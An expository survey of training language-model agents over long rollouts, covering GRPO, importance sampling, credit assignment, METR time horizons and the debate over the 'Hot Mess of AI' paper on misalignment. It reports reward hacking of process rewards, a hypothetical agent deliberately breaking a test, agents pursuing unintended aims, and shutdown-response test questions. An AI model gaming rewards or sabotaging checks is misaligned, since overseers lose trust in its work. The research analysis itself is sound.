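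Researchers compared pairs of runs on a puzzle that let them vary how deeply later steps depended on earlier ones. They tested whether the differences in error grew exponentially or as a power law. Power-law growth implies a Lyapunov exponent of zero.

| Dependency depth | Pairs that fit a power law better | Steps until growth levels off | Mean divergence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 13% | 11.9 | 0.12 |
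| 2 | 67% | 10.5 | 1.90 |
| 4 | 70% | 7.8 | 1.95 |
| 6 | 67% | 6.9 | 1.88 |
| 8 | 70% | 10.3 | 1.91 |

The exponential curve fitted better only at depth 1, where the runs hardly diverged. At greater depths the power law's advantage averaged less than one point of AIC, a standard score for comparing statistical models, which only slightly favours it. The growth levelled off after only 7 to 12 steps, so the two curves are hard to tell apart. The result does not establish a positive Lyapunov exponent, though Song and Cai describe it as "consistent with weak chaos".

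Recovery from errors counteracts divergence. If two coding agents make different mistakes and both read the same failing test, they may write the same correction. In the household tasks, Song and Cai estimated the probability of leaving a wrong belief about the world at 0.97, so the agents did not get stuck in their errors. But the probability of leaving a successful state was also high, at 0.82.

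The effect of an error could fade, and two runs converge statistically, without either run becoming reliable. If those figures were the chances of switching between one right and one wrong state at each step, the influence of the starting state would fall to about a tenth within ten steps, but the agent would still be wrong 46 per cent of the time.

An agent also has to notice its mistake before it can repair it. Song and Cai scored the validity of each action and the accuracy of the agent's picture of the task, both on a scale up to 1. On general research questions, the gap between the two scores reached 0.86 when agents drew intermediate conclusions, meaning they took valid actions based on a largely wrong picture of the task. Extra checking did not help everywhere. The customer-service agents did best with strong verification or no intervention, and the household agents did best with more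 exploration or memory.

Halo's summaries are a different kind of correction, because an external rule triggers each reset of the reasoning. They show that a reset can help, but not that agents repair their errors unprompted. The November survey does not settle whether feedback from tools stabilises an agent. A tool's output can break a repetition loop, but delayed feedback can destabilise mechanical systems that are stable without it.

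For training, the most direct test would be to start many runs from each of two almost identical repositories, or with each of two almost identical sets of weights, and compare success rates as tasks get longer. None of these studies ran this test on agents that use tools, so premise 4 remains unproven for such agents.

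## How training signals reach the steps of a long language model rollout

Even if a coding agent's rollouts were chaotic, training would not produce exploding Jacobian products across the agent's steps. Reinforcement learning of language agents normally uses the score-function gradient, so no derivative passes through the tools, the environment or the sampled tokens. Training differentiates only the log-probability of each token, through the layers of the network, and the number of layers does not grow with the length of the text.

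Premises 1 and 2 therefore do not describe this kind of training, but it has other limits, some of which also grow exponentially with rollout length.

### Group-based policy optimisation

PPO trains a critic alongside the policy. For a language model the critic is a second large network, which, as *RC-GRPO* (2026) notes, doubles the memory required. In 2024 Shao and colleagues introduced *group relative policy optimisation*, or GRPO, which has no critic and instead compares several attempts at the same task. *TSR* (2026) describes a version for agents that work in *turns*, each consisting of some text or a command from the model and the environment's response. One update has four steps:

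1. The model attempts the same task $G$ times. The attempts differ because the model samples its tokens at random.
2. A checker scores each complete rollout. The reward $R_i$ might be 1 if the repaired program passes its tests and 0 if it fails.
3. The training program converts each reward into an *advantage*, which measures how much better the rollout did than the rest of its group:

$$\hat A_i = \frac{R_i - \operatorname{mean}(R_1, \dots, R_G)}{\operatorname{std}(R_1, \dots, R_G) + \epsilon}.$$

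4. The program adjusts the weights to make every token the model wrote in rollout $i$ more likely if $\hat A_i$ is positive, and less likely if it is negative.

The mean is the baseline, and the small constant $\epsilon$ prevents division by zero. If two of eight rollouts succeed, the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43. Each token then has a weight of about 1.73 in the two successful rollouts and about −0.58 in the six failed ones. GRPO also uses PPO's clipping, which removes the incentive to change a token's probability beyond a set range.

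### One score for thousands of tokens

Suppose a coding agent searches the wrong directory for 20 commands, then finds the bug and repairs it. GRPO reinforces the wasted search as strongly as the repair. If another rollout fails because of a mistake in its last command, GRPO also discourages the good commands before it. These errors average out over many rollouts because useful commands occur more often in successful ones, but this takes a lot of data.

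An idealised example shows how much noise the irrelevant choices add to the gradient. An agent makes $T$ choices, each between two equally likely options, and only one choice affects the reward, which is +1 or −1. Each choice has its own parameter, scaled so that the derivative of the log-probability is +1 for one option and −1 for the other. For the choice that matters, the derivative and the reward have the same sign, so their product is always +1. For every other choice, the product is +1 or −1 at random. Averaged over $N$ rollouts, the useful component of the gradient is 1, and the other components form a random vector of length about $\sqrt{T/N}$.

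With 5,000 choices and 16 rollouts, the noise is about 18 times as large as the signal. It takes about 5,000 rollouts to make them equal. The data needed grows in proportion to the number of choices, which requires a lot of data but far less than exponential growth would. This calculation is only a rough guide because a real model uses the same weights for every token, so learning from one choice can help or interfere with learning from others.

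### When every attempt fails

If all rollouts in a group get the same reward, every advantage is zero and the group gives no training signal. This happens often when the task is long and only complete success counts. Suppose an agent performs each step correctly with probability 0.99 and cannot recover from a mistake. It then completes 500 steps with probability

$$0.99^{500} \approx 0.0066,$$

or 0.66 per cent. A group of 16 rollouts contains no success with probability $(1 - 0.0066)^{16}$, about 90 per cent. On average, the agent has to run 160 rollouts to get one group it can learn from. Small changes in reliability make a large difference:

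| Reliability per step | Success over 500 steps | Groups of 16 with no success |
|---|---|---|
| 98% | 0.004% | 99.9% |
| 99% | 0.66% | 90% |
| 99.5% | 8.2% | 26% |
| 99.9% | 61% | almost none |

This limit exists without chaos. Each step in the calculation succeeds or fails independently, so small differences do not grow. The exponential comes from multiplying 500 probabilities slightly below 1. A critic would not help at first either, because a critic trained only on failures predicts a reward of zero everywhere.

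The calculation depends heavily on the assumption that the agent never recovers from mistakes. If it notices and repairs nine out of ten mistakes, only one step in 1,000 causes a lasting failure, and the success rate rises from 0.66 per cent to 61 per cent. Recovery seems to matter in practice. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, from the evaluation organisation METR, attributes the growing length of the tasks that models can complete mainly to greater reliability and a better ability to adapt to mistakes.

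Shorter tasks also help. At 99 per cent reliability per step, the agent completes a 100-step task in 37 per cent of its attempts, and fewer than one group in 1,000 has no successful attempts.

### Learning from an older policy's rollouts

Long rollouts take time to generate, so training programs often reuse a batch of them for several updates, or update the model while other copies are still generating rollouts. The rollouts then come from an older policy $\mu$ rather than the current policy $\pi_\theta$. *VESPO* (2026) points out that the two policies can differ even with identical weights if separate software handles generation and training.

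*Importance sampling* corrects for the difference by weighting each rollout by how much more likely it is under the new policy than under the old one. The environment's probabilities cancel, which leaves a product of one ratio per token:

$$W = \prod_{t=1}^{T} r_t, \qquad r_t = \frac{\pi_\theta(a_t \mid h_t)}{\mu(a_t \mid h_t)}.$$

Here $a_t$ is a token and $h_t$ the history before it. The correction is unbiased, but the variance of $W$ grows exponentially with the length of the rollout. Suppose the logarithms of the ratios are independent and normally distributed with a standard deviation of 0.02, so that a typical token's probability has changed by about 2 per cent. The variance of $W$ is then $e^{0.0004\,T} - 1$, which is about 0.5 for 1,000 tokens, 54 for 10,000 and nine million for 40,000. When the variance is large, a few rollouts with very large weights determine almost all of the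 update. According to *Baselines and Score Centering in Policy Gradient Estimation* (2026), the weights of long agent rollouts can span several orders of magnitude.

Like a product of Jacobians, this product accumulates small factors over many steps. But it measures the difference between two policies, so it can explode even in a stable environment, and it equals 1 when the data come from the current policy.

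The usual way to avoid the product is to weight each token by its own ratio $r_t$. This *token-level correction* has far less variance, but *FlashREINFORCE* (2026) shows that it corrects only the probabilities of the actions at each stored history, while the histories themselves still come from the old policy. Suppose the old agent began by searching for a function's name in half of its rollouts, and the new one does so in 90 per cent. Half of the stored histories still begin some other way. Token-level ratios adjust for what the new agent would do next in those histories, but not for how rarely it would reach them.

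The token-level estimate is therefore unbiased for a slightly different objective, in which the new policy's actions are evaluated in situations the old policy reached. *FlashREINFORCE* bounds the gap between the two objectives and finds that it grows with the total drift between the policies over the trajectory, so a longer rollout needs a smaller change per token, or fresher data, to keep the same accuracy.

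Between these extremes, *Rethinking Importance Sampling in LLM Policy Optimization* (2026) proposes multiplying the ratios only up to the current token. This corrects the history exactly and omits the later ratios, which would add only variance. If each later ratio can be as large as 1.01, omitting 1,000 of them removes a factor of up to about 21,000. Tokens near the end of a long rollout are still weighted by a long product of ratios.

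GSPO, a sequence-level method, instead uses the geometric mean of all the ratios, $W^{1/T}$. The weights stay close to 1, but they no longer represent the true difference in probability. If every ratio is 1.001, the correct weight is about 2.7 for a rollout of 1,000 tokens and 22,000 for one of 10,000. GSPO gives both a weight of 1.001. *VESPO* criticises this length-dependent bias.

*Clip Your Sequences Fairly* (2025) nevertheless argues that a sequence-level weight suits training in which all tokens share one advantage. When two answers begin with the same words but the new policy prefers how one of them continues, token-level ratios give the shared beginning the same weight in both, whereas a sequence-level weight can give it more weight in the preferred answer. *Multiscale Policy Optimization for Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) compromises by multiplying the ratios within each turn, so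 each product covers at most a few hundred tokens if the turns are short.

### Giving each turn its own credit

To reduce the noise from a single score, many recent methods estimate an advantage for each step or turn. GiGPO (Feng et al., 2025) finds *anchor states*, situations that recur within a group of rollouts. If four rollouts reach the same web page, two click on a product and later succeed, and two go back and later fail, GiGPO gives the click a positive advantage within this small group. It adds this step-level advantage to the advantage of the whole rollout and needs no extra rollouts.

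*When Denser Credit Is Not Enough* (2026) finds that GiGPO's estimates are sensitive to small or unbalanced anchor groups. Suppose two rollouts take different actions from the same state, neither action affects the result, and each rollout succeeds with probability one half. The results differ half of the time, and GiGPO then gives one action positive credit and the other negative credit purely by chance. *PTGPO* (2026) notes that comparing rollouts from a shared state can also confuse an action's effect with the effects of later decisions. For example, an agent may open the right page and then buy the wrong product. PTGPO therefore arranges the continuations from each anchor state in a tree and groups those that begin with the same actions.

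*Hindsight credit assignment* uses the result in a different way. It asks how much more common an action is among successful rollouts than among all rollouts from the same state. By Bayes's rule,

$$\frac{P(a \mid s, \text{success})}{\pi(a \mid s)} = \frac{P(\text{success} \mid s, a)}{P(\text{success} \mid s)}.$$

If an agent runs the tests before editing in 30 per cent of its rollouts from some state, but in 60 per cent of the successful ones, then rollouts in which it runs the tests first succeed twice as often as the average rollout from that state. *GraphHCA* (2026) explains that the difficulty lies in estimating the second figure, the probability of the action given success. The original method trained an extra model to estimate it, and a later one, HCAPO, runs the policy again with the outcome included in its input. All versions need some successes to learn from.

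Critics can assign credit even in states that never recur. PPO usually trains them with *generalised advantage estimation*, which adds up the critic's later prediction errors and multiplies their weight by a constant factor for each step back. With a factor of 0.99 and 200 tokens per turn, an error ten turns later has a weight of about $2 \times 10^{-9}$ if every token counts as a step, and 0.90 if every turn does. In the first case, the critic has to learn almost all the long-range effects itself, as the critic did at the end of a short derivative window in the robot experiments.

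*Turn-PPO* (2025) applies PPO with each turn as one step and reports more stable training and better credit assignment across several tasks and model sizes. Training remained very sensitive to the learning rate, and the critic needed a higher rate than the policy. *Multiscale Policy Optimization for Long-Horizon LLM Agents* also passes credit from turn to turn, then adjusts it for individual tokens without changing the turn's average. *ProAct* (2026) adds a Monte Carlo critic to GRPO and PPO, so that an action's advantage reflects its estimated long-run value instead of its immediate reward.

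*Process rewards* score the intermediate work. *Contextual Credit Policy Optimization* (2026) describes several kinds, including TRACE, which derives a reward for each turn from the probability that a fixed language model assigns to the correct answer. *TRCA* (2026) scores each transition against a rubric. When only complete success counts and every rollout fails, GRPO and hindsight provide no signal, but process rewards still can. However, an agent may learn to earn the intermediate rewards without finishing the task. *RC-GRPO* cites a 2025 study, RAGEN, in which agents overfitted to reasoning patterns that earned local rewards. RAGEN addressed this by rewarding whole trajectories, which brings back the problem of credit assignment.

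### Limiting the horizon during training

Designers can also start with short rollouts and lengthen them as the agent improves. *AgentGym-RL* (2025) found in preliminary experiments that starting with many turns often led to redundant reasoning and unproductive actions, and eventually to a collapse in training. Its method, ScalingInter-RL, raises the maximum number of turns in stages. *Long-MDR* (2026) does the same for agents that research questions using text and images. In one run, a fixed limit of 75 turns brought little early improvement on validation questions, and much of the text in the long rollouts used computation without affecting the result.

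*Thinking vs. Doing* (2025) trained web agents to imitate their own successful rollouts. Agents trained with a short step limit often stopped too early in later tests, even when they had plenty of steps left. Agents trained with a limit of 20 steps learned slowly because credit assignment was noisy, but after several rounds they began to develop more robust policies.

*LexiHorizon* (2026) compared limits of 64,000 and 128,000 tokens on the total text available to a nine-billion-parameter search agent. With the shorter limit, many rollouts ran out of room before the agent gave an answer. The agent's responses became much shorter, it used its tools less, and it did worse on benchmarks than the agent with the longer limit. With the longer limit, tool use rose gradually and then levelled off. This resembles truncation bias, because a long search uses up tokens immediately but its benefit comes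 only after the cutoff.

*Elastic Horizon* (2026) adjusts the horizon limit in response to training instead of following a fixed schedule. Its controller settled in the same range whether it started from a high or a low value, and horizons beyond that range brought little further benefit. The best horizon therefore appears to depend on what the agent can already do, much as the best derivative window for a robot changed during training.

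Curricula can also make success less rare. *h1* (2025) joins school maths problems into chains, so that later problems depend on earlier answers, and trains a three-billion-parameter model on progressively longer chains. At 90 per cent accuracy per problem, a model solves a chain of 50 only 0.5 per cent of the time. But a model that can reliably solve chains of 49 will often solve a chain of 50, so it gets useful feedback at each stage. In the paper's theoretical analysis, a curriculum reduces the training time from exponential in the horizon to polynomial. The trained model also improved on unchained competition problems, so training on short pieces can help with longer reasoning.

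Accuracy on single problems did not fully explain performance on the chains. *R-Horizon* (2025) reports a similar gap in a reasoning model trained with response limits that grew from 8,000 to 32,000 tokens. Scores rose by 36.6 per cent on single problems from the AIME 2024 competition, but by only 9.1 per cent on pairs of them. If these are percentage points and the model solved the two problems in a pair independently, the gain on pairs should have been at least about 13 points, whatever the starting score. The last increase in the limit, from 16,000 to 32,000 tokens, made responses much longer but did not substantially improve either score.

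### Evolution strategies with billions of parameters

Evolution strategies perturb the weights once and score whole rollouts, so they need no ratios or credit assignment within the rollout. Qiu and colleagues point out that this suits tasks whose only reward comes at the end. Their method improved every language model they tested, including some on which reinforcement learning failed.

The success of evolution strategies with 30 perturbed copies is surprising because almost all random directions in a space with billions of dimensions are nearly perpendicular to the gradient. With $N$ perturbations of $d$ parameters, the estimated gradient's component perpendicular to the true gradient is about $\sqrt{d/N}$ times as long as its component along it. For seven billion parameters and 30 perturbations, this ratio is about 15,000. *The Evolution Strategies Paradox* (2026) likewise reports that the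 model moves 15,000 units in irrelevant directions for every unit it moves in the direction of improvement.

The paper's explanation is that this movement does little harm as long as the reward surface is flat enough in the irrelevant directions. A short calculation shows why the number of parameters can then drop out. If an update moves the weights a distance $\alpha$ in the useful direction, the square of the sideways distance is about $\alpha^2 d/N$. Let $C$ be the sum of the downward curvatures of the reward in all directions, so that the average curvature is $C/d$. The sideways movement then costs about

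$$\frac12 \cdot \frac{\alpha^2 d}{N} \cdot \frac{C}{d} = \frac{\alpha^2 C}{2N}.$$

The step raises the reward by an amount proportional to $\alpha$ and lowers it by an amount proportional to $\alpha^2$, so a small enough step improves the reward even when almost all of the movement is irrelevant. The number of perturbations needed depends on the total curvature, which may be modest if most directions barely affect the reward.

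*Hyper-ES* (2026) starts from the same geometry but concludes that direct evolution strategies are ineffective and unstable for large language models, because repeated irrelevant movements can carry a model far from its pretrained weights. If these movements are independent, they partly cancel, and the ratio of irrelevant to useful movement falls from 15,000 to about 1,500 after 100 updates, but the net irrelevant movement keeps growing. Hyper-ES therefore searches only a small set of directions built from earlier descent directions. Qiu and colleagues' results show that direct search can work, so the disagreement is mainly about how often it works and for how long.

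Even a small population can require many rollouts. *Evolution Strategies at the Hyperscale* (2025) notes that the earlier studies of reasoning collected hundreds of rollouts for each perturbation. Thirty copies with 200 rollouts each would require 6,000 rollouts per update. The paper also reports that training a language model from scratch required large populations, so the result for 30 copies applies to a model that has already learned a great deal.

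Evolution strategies do not solve the problem of rare success either. If all the perturbed copies of the model score zero on a 500-step task, there are no score differences to guide the update. The evidence from billion-parameter models comes mainly from reasoning problems, rather than from agents that use tools for hundreds of turns.

### How long a task trained agents can complete

METR measures the length of tasks by the time a human expert needs. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* fits a curve that predicts a model's success from the human time. The *50 per cent time horizon* is the task length at which the predicted success rate is one half. These are some of the results:

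| Model | METR's measurement | 50 per cent time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| o3 | April 2025 | about 1 hour 50 minutes |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | about 2 hours 17 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | December 2025 | about 5 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | about 12 hours |
| GPT-6 Astra | November 2026 | about a work week |

The figures for the two Claude models come from Cotra (2026), *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*. Cotra, who works at METR, warns that the uncertainty range for Opus 4.6 is 5.3 to 66 hours. By May 2026 METR considered all measurements above 16 hours unreliable with its existing tasks. In November it published new results, based on a set with much longer tasks, in Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, reports the work-week figure from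 this update and a doubling time of about 3.6 months, and notes that most human times in the new set are estimates.

These results are strong evidence against the claim that long tasks in general are out of reach. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) credits reinforcement learning with gains in coding and mathematics, where a program can check the answers. METR excludes tasks that people could split into independent parts. A thousand one-hour maths problems count as one-hour tasks, but debugging a complex system counts as a long task when each repair reveals new problems.

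But a task that takes a person a week doesn't necessarily require a very long rollout. METR stresses that the time horizon measures difficulty rather than how long an agent works, and that agents often take fewer actions than people because they can write a program in one go. The measurements also don't show which training produced the ability. A model may have learned to complete long tasks by training on shorter ones, as in the experiments with chained maths problems, or it may have gained much of its skill in pretraining.

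The distribution of successes also fits poorly with a constant chance of failure at every step. On tasks that took people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. If each of these tasks had a success rate near one half, six attempts at the same task would all succeed less than 2 per cent of the time. Tasks of similar length can therefore differ greatly in how hard they are for a model, but length still matters. Fithian (2026) reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 models in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, and found that difficulty for the models hardly changed between 2 and 30 minutes of human time. Outside that range, it rose almost linearly with the logarithm of human time, so going from 3-minute to 30-minute tasks was much easier than going from 30-minute to 5-hour tasks.

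Horizons also vary widely between kinds of work. METR (2026) reported in January that they were 40 to 100 times shorter for vision-based computer tasks than for software. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) stated in September that agents within the company could carry out well-defined research tasks of up to a few days under human direction. Figures the company released in November, reported in Udinmwen's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (2026), were more mixed. Without help, agents completed 46 per cent of research tasks lasting two to four hours, but they failed 75 per cent of complex programming tasks on the software that runs trained models.

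*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compared internal data from OpenAI and Google with estimates extrapolated from METR's measurements. At an 80 per cent success rate, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's and 41 times as long as Google's. Everyday research tasks are less clearly specified and harder to score than METR's, so the kind of task could explain this gap as much as task length.

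## Which long-run behaviours training can shape reliably

The argument from chaos concludes that end-to-end training cannot reliably produce some long-run behaviours. It has four premises: (1) derivatives grow exponentially with the horizon, (2) such derivatives give no usable update with a practical amount of computation, (3) every method that avoids them loses something training needs, and (4) real agents' rollouts have such derivatives. How much each premise matters depends on the behaviour. For example, a habit that lasts for thousands of steps may need a training signal that reaches back only one step.

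### Sorting behaviours by the signal they need

Some habits can be checked at each step. If a coding agent should run the tests after every edit, training can reward or penalise it right after each edit. Premise 3 fails for these habits, because cutting the signal after a single step loses nothing needed to learn them. The agent still needs practice in late states as well as early ones, so that it keeps running the tests at step 500.

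Training a policy to correct deviations, such as a robot starting to fall, requires a training signal that covers the few steps a correction takes to work. Premises 1 and 2 can apply early in training. For example, the Hopper's objective looked fractal before training but smooth afterwards. If training gets through this early phase, learning the behaviour removes the obstacle.

Training can succeed while the system remains chaotic if the target is an average over many runs. In the water simulation, premises 1 and 2 held for the pathwise gradient, but training with the score-function method still matched the measured diffusion rate. Premise 3 failed because the task did not need the derivatives that the score-function method discards.

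Premise 3 is strongest when the benefit of a choice comes much later, as with the robot that winds a spring. In such cases, truncating the derivative gives the wrong gradient even without chaos, and a critic helps only if its training data include different amounts of winding.

The first three premises can all hold when an exact result depends on a narrow sequence of actions. Suppose an agent must land within 0.01 of a chosen value after 50 steps of the rule "double the number and drop the whole part". If it controls only the starting number, it must set that number to within about $10^{-17}$. Random guessing would find a suitable start in about 50 attempts, but the agent could not reproduce it under any realistic amount of noise. Averaged over such noise, every start succeeds about 2 per cent of the time, so the smoothed objective is flat and sampling methods have no slope to follow.

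The same task becomes easy if the agent can observe the number and nudge it once, seven steps before the end. Seven doublings magnify the nudge 128-fold, so a nudge of at most 0.004 in either direction can reach any target, and it only has to be accurate to about 0.00008. Chaos therefore rules out exact results mainly when the agent has to fix its actions far in advance. Even without chaos, narrow solutions can be hard to train because action noise can erase them from the objective, as it probably did for the hovering quadrotor.

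### Working too hard too early

Delayed harm causes the same problem as delayed benefits. In *Completion vs Optimality*, Maass and Janzen (2026) simulated two physically demanding careers, a bricklayer's 49 working years and a basketball player's 20 seasons in the NBA. Each year the agent divides its time among several activities and chooses how hard to work. The activity that pays best also does the most damage, which never heals and gradually reduces what the agent can earn. A second variable measures how well the body has lasted. It starts at 1 and declines faster once it falls below 0.6. The bricklayer's career ends early if the main activity takes up less than 15 per cent of working time over five years.

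Across 20 training runs with PPO, the bricklayer stopped work at an average age of 27.8 instead of 65, always because the main activity's share had fallen below a threshold. Maass and Janzen then let training rollouts continue past that point, with a penalty for each year below the threshold, and the average age fell to 24.7. They attribute this drop to the penalty, which outweighed the main activity's higher reward and pushed its share towards zero.

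When the division of time was fixed in advance and training adjusted only the effort, all ten runs reached age 65. But eight of them worked at maximum effort from the first year and slowed down as the body wore out. They ended with a preservation score of 0.52. *Backward induction* reached 0.79 with steady, low effort. It works from the last year back to the first, calculating the best action in every possible state from the values already found for the following year. This took less than two hours on one processor.

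The comparison is uneven because backward induction uses a complete model of the career and has direct access to the hidden damage, while the trained policies had only an indirect signal of it. One later run reached 0.846 by choosing less effort than the lowest level backward induction had considered, so the score of 0.79 is not a strict upper limit. The result still shows that a good plan existed and that training usually missed it.

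Chaos did not cause these failures. PPO differentiates no environment steps, and damage that never heals cannot keep returning to the same region, as a chaotic state does. In the simplified model that Maass and Janzen use to explain the early overwork, damage below its maximum follows

$$D_{t+1} = D_t + \kappa e_t,$$

where $e_t$ is the effort and $\kappa$ the damage per unit of effort. The derivative of later damage with respect to earlier damage is exactly 1, so an extra unit in the first year is still one unit at the end.

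They then calculate the first policy-gradient update for an agent that initially chooses high effort $e_H$ and low effort $e_L$ equally often. If $\theta$ controls the choice in the first year, the expected gradient is

$$\tfrac14 \big[ Q(0, e_H) - Q(0, e_L) \big],$$

where $Q(0, e)$ is the expected total reward after effort $e$ in the first year, with all later efforts chosen at random. High effort can have the larger total because it pays immediately, while an agent that goes on to choose at random makes poor use of a well-preserved body. The gradient is then correct for the current policy but leads towards a poor plan. Maass and Janzen prove that it favours high effort for horizons up to a critical length, which they put at 6 to 14 seasons for the basketball player.

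The training records fit this explanation. All eight overworking policies reached maximum first-year effort within the first 1 per cent of training. Policies trained on 13, 20, 30 or 49 years ended with almost the same preservation score, whereas exponential growth with the horizon should have made the scores clearly different. Starting the policy at low effort helped only a little, raising the number of runs that avoided overworking from two in ten to four.

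The failure to finish had other causes. The agent could not see how it had divided its time in earlier years, although the rule for ending its career depended on that division. Its damage signal became informative only above 0.3, but the average career ended at 0.16. The basketball simulation gave similar results, but the gap was smaller, at 0.15, and the agent overworked in only four runs in ten. The two simulations share the same software, so the second tests different settings and is not an independent replication.

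### How consistently do language models fail?

Language model agents may also finish a long task but fail in a different way each time. *The Hot Mess of AI* (Hägele et al., January 2026) studies this kind of failure. It treats a language model as a dynamical system, which traces a path through a space of possible states as it writes or acts. It defines an *optimiser* as a system that steers towards one goal, which very few dynamical systems do. Training has to turn the model into an optimiser and also give it the intended goal. Hägele and colleagues ask which of these training has not fully achieved when a capable model fails.

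To find out, they split a model's error into two parts:

$$\text{error} = \text{bias}^2 + \text{variance}, \qquad \text{error-incoherence} = \frac{\text{variance}}{\text{error}}.$$

Bias is the error that comes from the model's average answer being wrong, and variance is the error that comes from its answers changing between runs. For each software repair in SWE-bench, it was recorded which unit tests the repair passed. If a test fails in a share $p$ of the runs, its error is $p$, its squared bias is $p^2$ and its variance is $p(1-p)$. Its error-incoherence, the share of the error due to variance, is therefore $1-p$. A test that always fails has an error-incoherence of 0, and one that fails in one run out of ten has an error-incoherence of 0.9.

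This calculation does not depend on why the agent failed. An agent that deliberately broke the same test in the same way in one run out of ten would also score 0.9. High error-incoherence therefore means that the outcome varies between runs, but the failures could all have the same cause.

Hägele and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the openly available Qwen3 family. Besides SWE-bench, they used multiple-choice questions on science (GPQA) and general knowledge (MMLU), and questions about AI safety, such as how the model would respond to being disconnected. Runs varied because of random sampling and, for GPQA and MMLU, also because the worked examples in the prompt changed.

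In all these settings, error-incoherence rose with the length of the reasoning or the number of actions. Questions that need long reasoning tend to be harder, but on both GPQA and SWE-bench, longer attempts at the same question also had clearly higher error-incoherence than shorter ones, at similar accuracy. On SWE-bench, if two groups of runs have the same total number of test failures, the group with higher error-incoherence spreads them over more different tests instead of repeatedly failing the same ones.

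Larger models in the Qwen3 family, up to 32 billion parameters, made fewer errors at every level of difficulty, and their errors on easy MMLU questions were more consistent. But on the hardest questions, bias fell faster than variance as models grew, so error-incoherence tended to rise, though the trend was noisy. Reasoning length predicted error-incoherence better than model size did.

Letting models think for longer by setting a larger reasoning budget improved accuracy and slightly reduced error-incoherence for every model except Sonnet 4. The difference between naturally long and short attempts was much larger. Hägele and colleagues suggest that bigger budgets allow more backtracking and correction, but they could not inspect how the commercial models implement these budgets.

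Averaging several answers, called *ensembling*, reduced variance as theory predicts. With o4-mini on GPQA, averaging $E$ answers divided the variance by about $E$ and left the bias unchanged. If bias and variance each initially make up half of the error, averaging 32 answers reduces error-incoherence from 0.5 to about 0.03. An agent acting in the world usually cannot average attempts this way, because it cannot return to the starting state for each one.

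The paper also includes a survey from *The hot mess theory of AI misalignment*, an earlier essay by Sohl-Dickstein (2023), one of the paper's authors. Five people ranked 60 animals, humans, organisations and AI models by intelligence, and six others ranked them by coherence. Entities judged more intelligent tended to be judged less coherent. These rankings are the impressions of eleven people and provide little evidence about what training can achieve.

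### Transformers that imitate an optimiser

Hägele and colleagues wrote an optimiser that descends a bowl-shaped function of four variables, steep in some directions and shallow in others, and recorded 20,000 of its runs. They then trained new transformers, with between 47,000 and 5 million parameters, to predict the optimiser's next move from its current position, written as digits. To test each model, they started it at 4,096 different points and had it make 2,048 moves in a row from each, feeding its predicted positions back in as input.

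Error-incoherence rose as the runs went on. Small models eventually lost the right path and stalled, which limited their variance. Larger models followed the path for longer, and increasing model size reduced bias much faster than variance. Hägele and colleagues conclude that the models learn the correct objective sooner than they learn to pursue it reliably over a long sequence of moves.

But the models were trained only on single moves, and none learned from the outcome of its own rollout, so the experiment tests what happens without end-to-end training. List and colleagues' physics simulators made smaller errors after training on their own predictions, and such training might help here too.

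The choice of optimiser may also explain part of the result. The optimiser's steps are always the same length, 0.005, so it keeps moving around the minimum instead of settling there. A model that copied it perfectly would end at points scattered around the minimum, and nearly all of its remaining error would be variance. Error-incoherence should therefore rise towards 1 as models get better at copying this optimiser.

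### From inconsistent failures to a limit on training

To establish that chaos limits training, researchers would first have to show that small differences between runs grow. Inconsistent failures alone don't show this, because fresh random draws at each step can scatter the results without that growth. Researchers would then have to train models on complete rollouts of increasing length and find that the inconsistency remained despite ample data. They would also have to rule out ordinary obstacles such as rare success and delayed credit.

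*The Hot Mess of AI* does not supply this evidence. Hägele and colleagues state that they did not explore the mechanism behind the rise in error-incoherence, but they offer two general reasons to expect the rise. The first is that variance tends to accumulate unless something corrects it, which is true with or without chaos. The second is that systems that optimise a fixed loss have "measure zero" among all dynamical systems, so a system picked at random would almost never be one of them.

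RobertM (2026), in *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case*, answers the second reason with a passage written by Claude. Systems that produce grammatical English also have measure zero, yet training produces them routinely because it searches in a particular direction instead of picking systems at random. In a reply to the post, a co-author of the "Hot Mess" paper accepted the comparison and said the point was that developers have to work hard for almost every interesting property. If so, the measure-zero argument gives no reason to think that consistent pursuit of a goal is harder to train than grammar.

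RobertM also objects to calling a share of the error "incoherence". A model with a variance of 0.001 and a bias of 0.000001 would be almost entirely incoherent by this measure, although it hardly ever fails. He sees no reason why such a model could not pursue harmful goals coherently. The author replied that this would still be a much better position, since any unintended goal would not stay the same across runs or over time. This does not follow, as the agent that breaks one test in a tenth of its runs shows. Its unintended behaviour is always the same, and the error looks like variance only because the behaviour is rare.

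They also disagreed about model size. RobertM argues that in most experiments consistency stayed the same or improved in larger models, and that the abstract emphasises the exceptions. The author counted settings rather than individual experiments and found that error-incoherence clearly rose with model size in two out of three, the survey and the synthetic optimiser. Neither involves a language model attempting a real task, so the mixed results from Qwen3 and the other model families are more relevant.

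Hägele and colleagues also agreed that "coherence" had caused confusion and suggested "cross-sample error-consistency" as a more precise name. They agreed that some of the writing overstated the implications for superintelligence, and they revised the accompanying blog post. The revised version calls the link between long tasks and variance their most robust finding and describes the relationship with model intelligence as inconsistent.

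*Another short critique of the Anthropic hot mess paper* questions even the robust finding. A short chain of plausible reasoning may support only one or two possible answers, while a long chain can support more. Longer attempts at the same question would then give more varied answers because of the question rather than the model. The correlation would remain, but it would not show that longer reasoning makes a model less consistent. This explanation fits multiple-choice questions better than software repairs, where the agent has no list of answers to choose from.

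Cases from 2026 of agents consistently pursuing an unintended aim over long runs also show that long rollouts don't always produce inconsistent failures.

### Two inferences for safety

If training through long rollouts were as unreliable as the argument from chaos claims, a reassuring inference would be that it would seldom produce a consistent, long-range goal by accident. Such a goal requires many actions to fit together over a long period, which a noisy training signal would rarely bring about. Hägele and colleagues reach a similar conclusion from their results, without relying on chaos. They expect future failures to look more like industrial accidents. Their hypothetical example is an AI that intends to run a nuclear power plant but gets distracted by French poetry.

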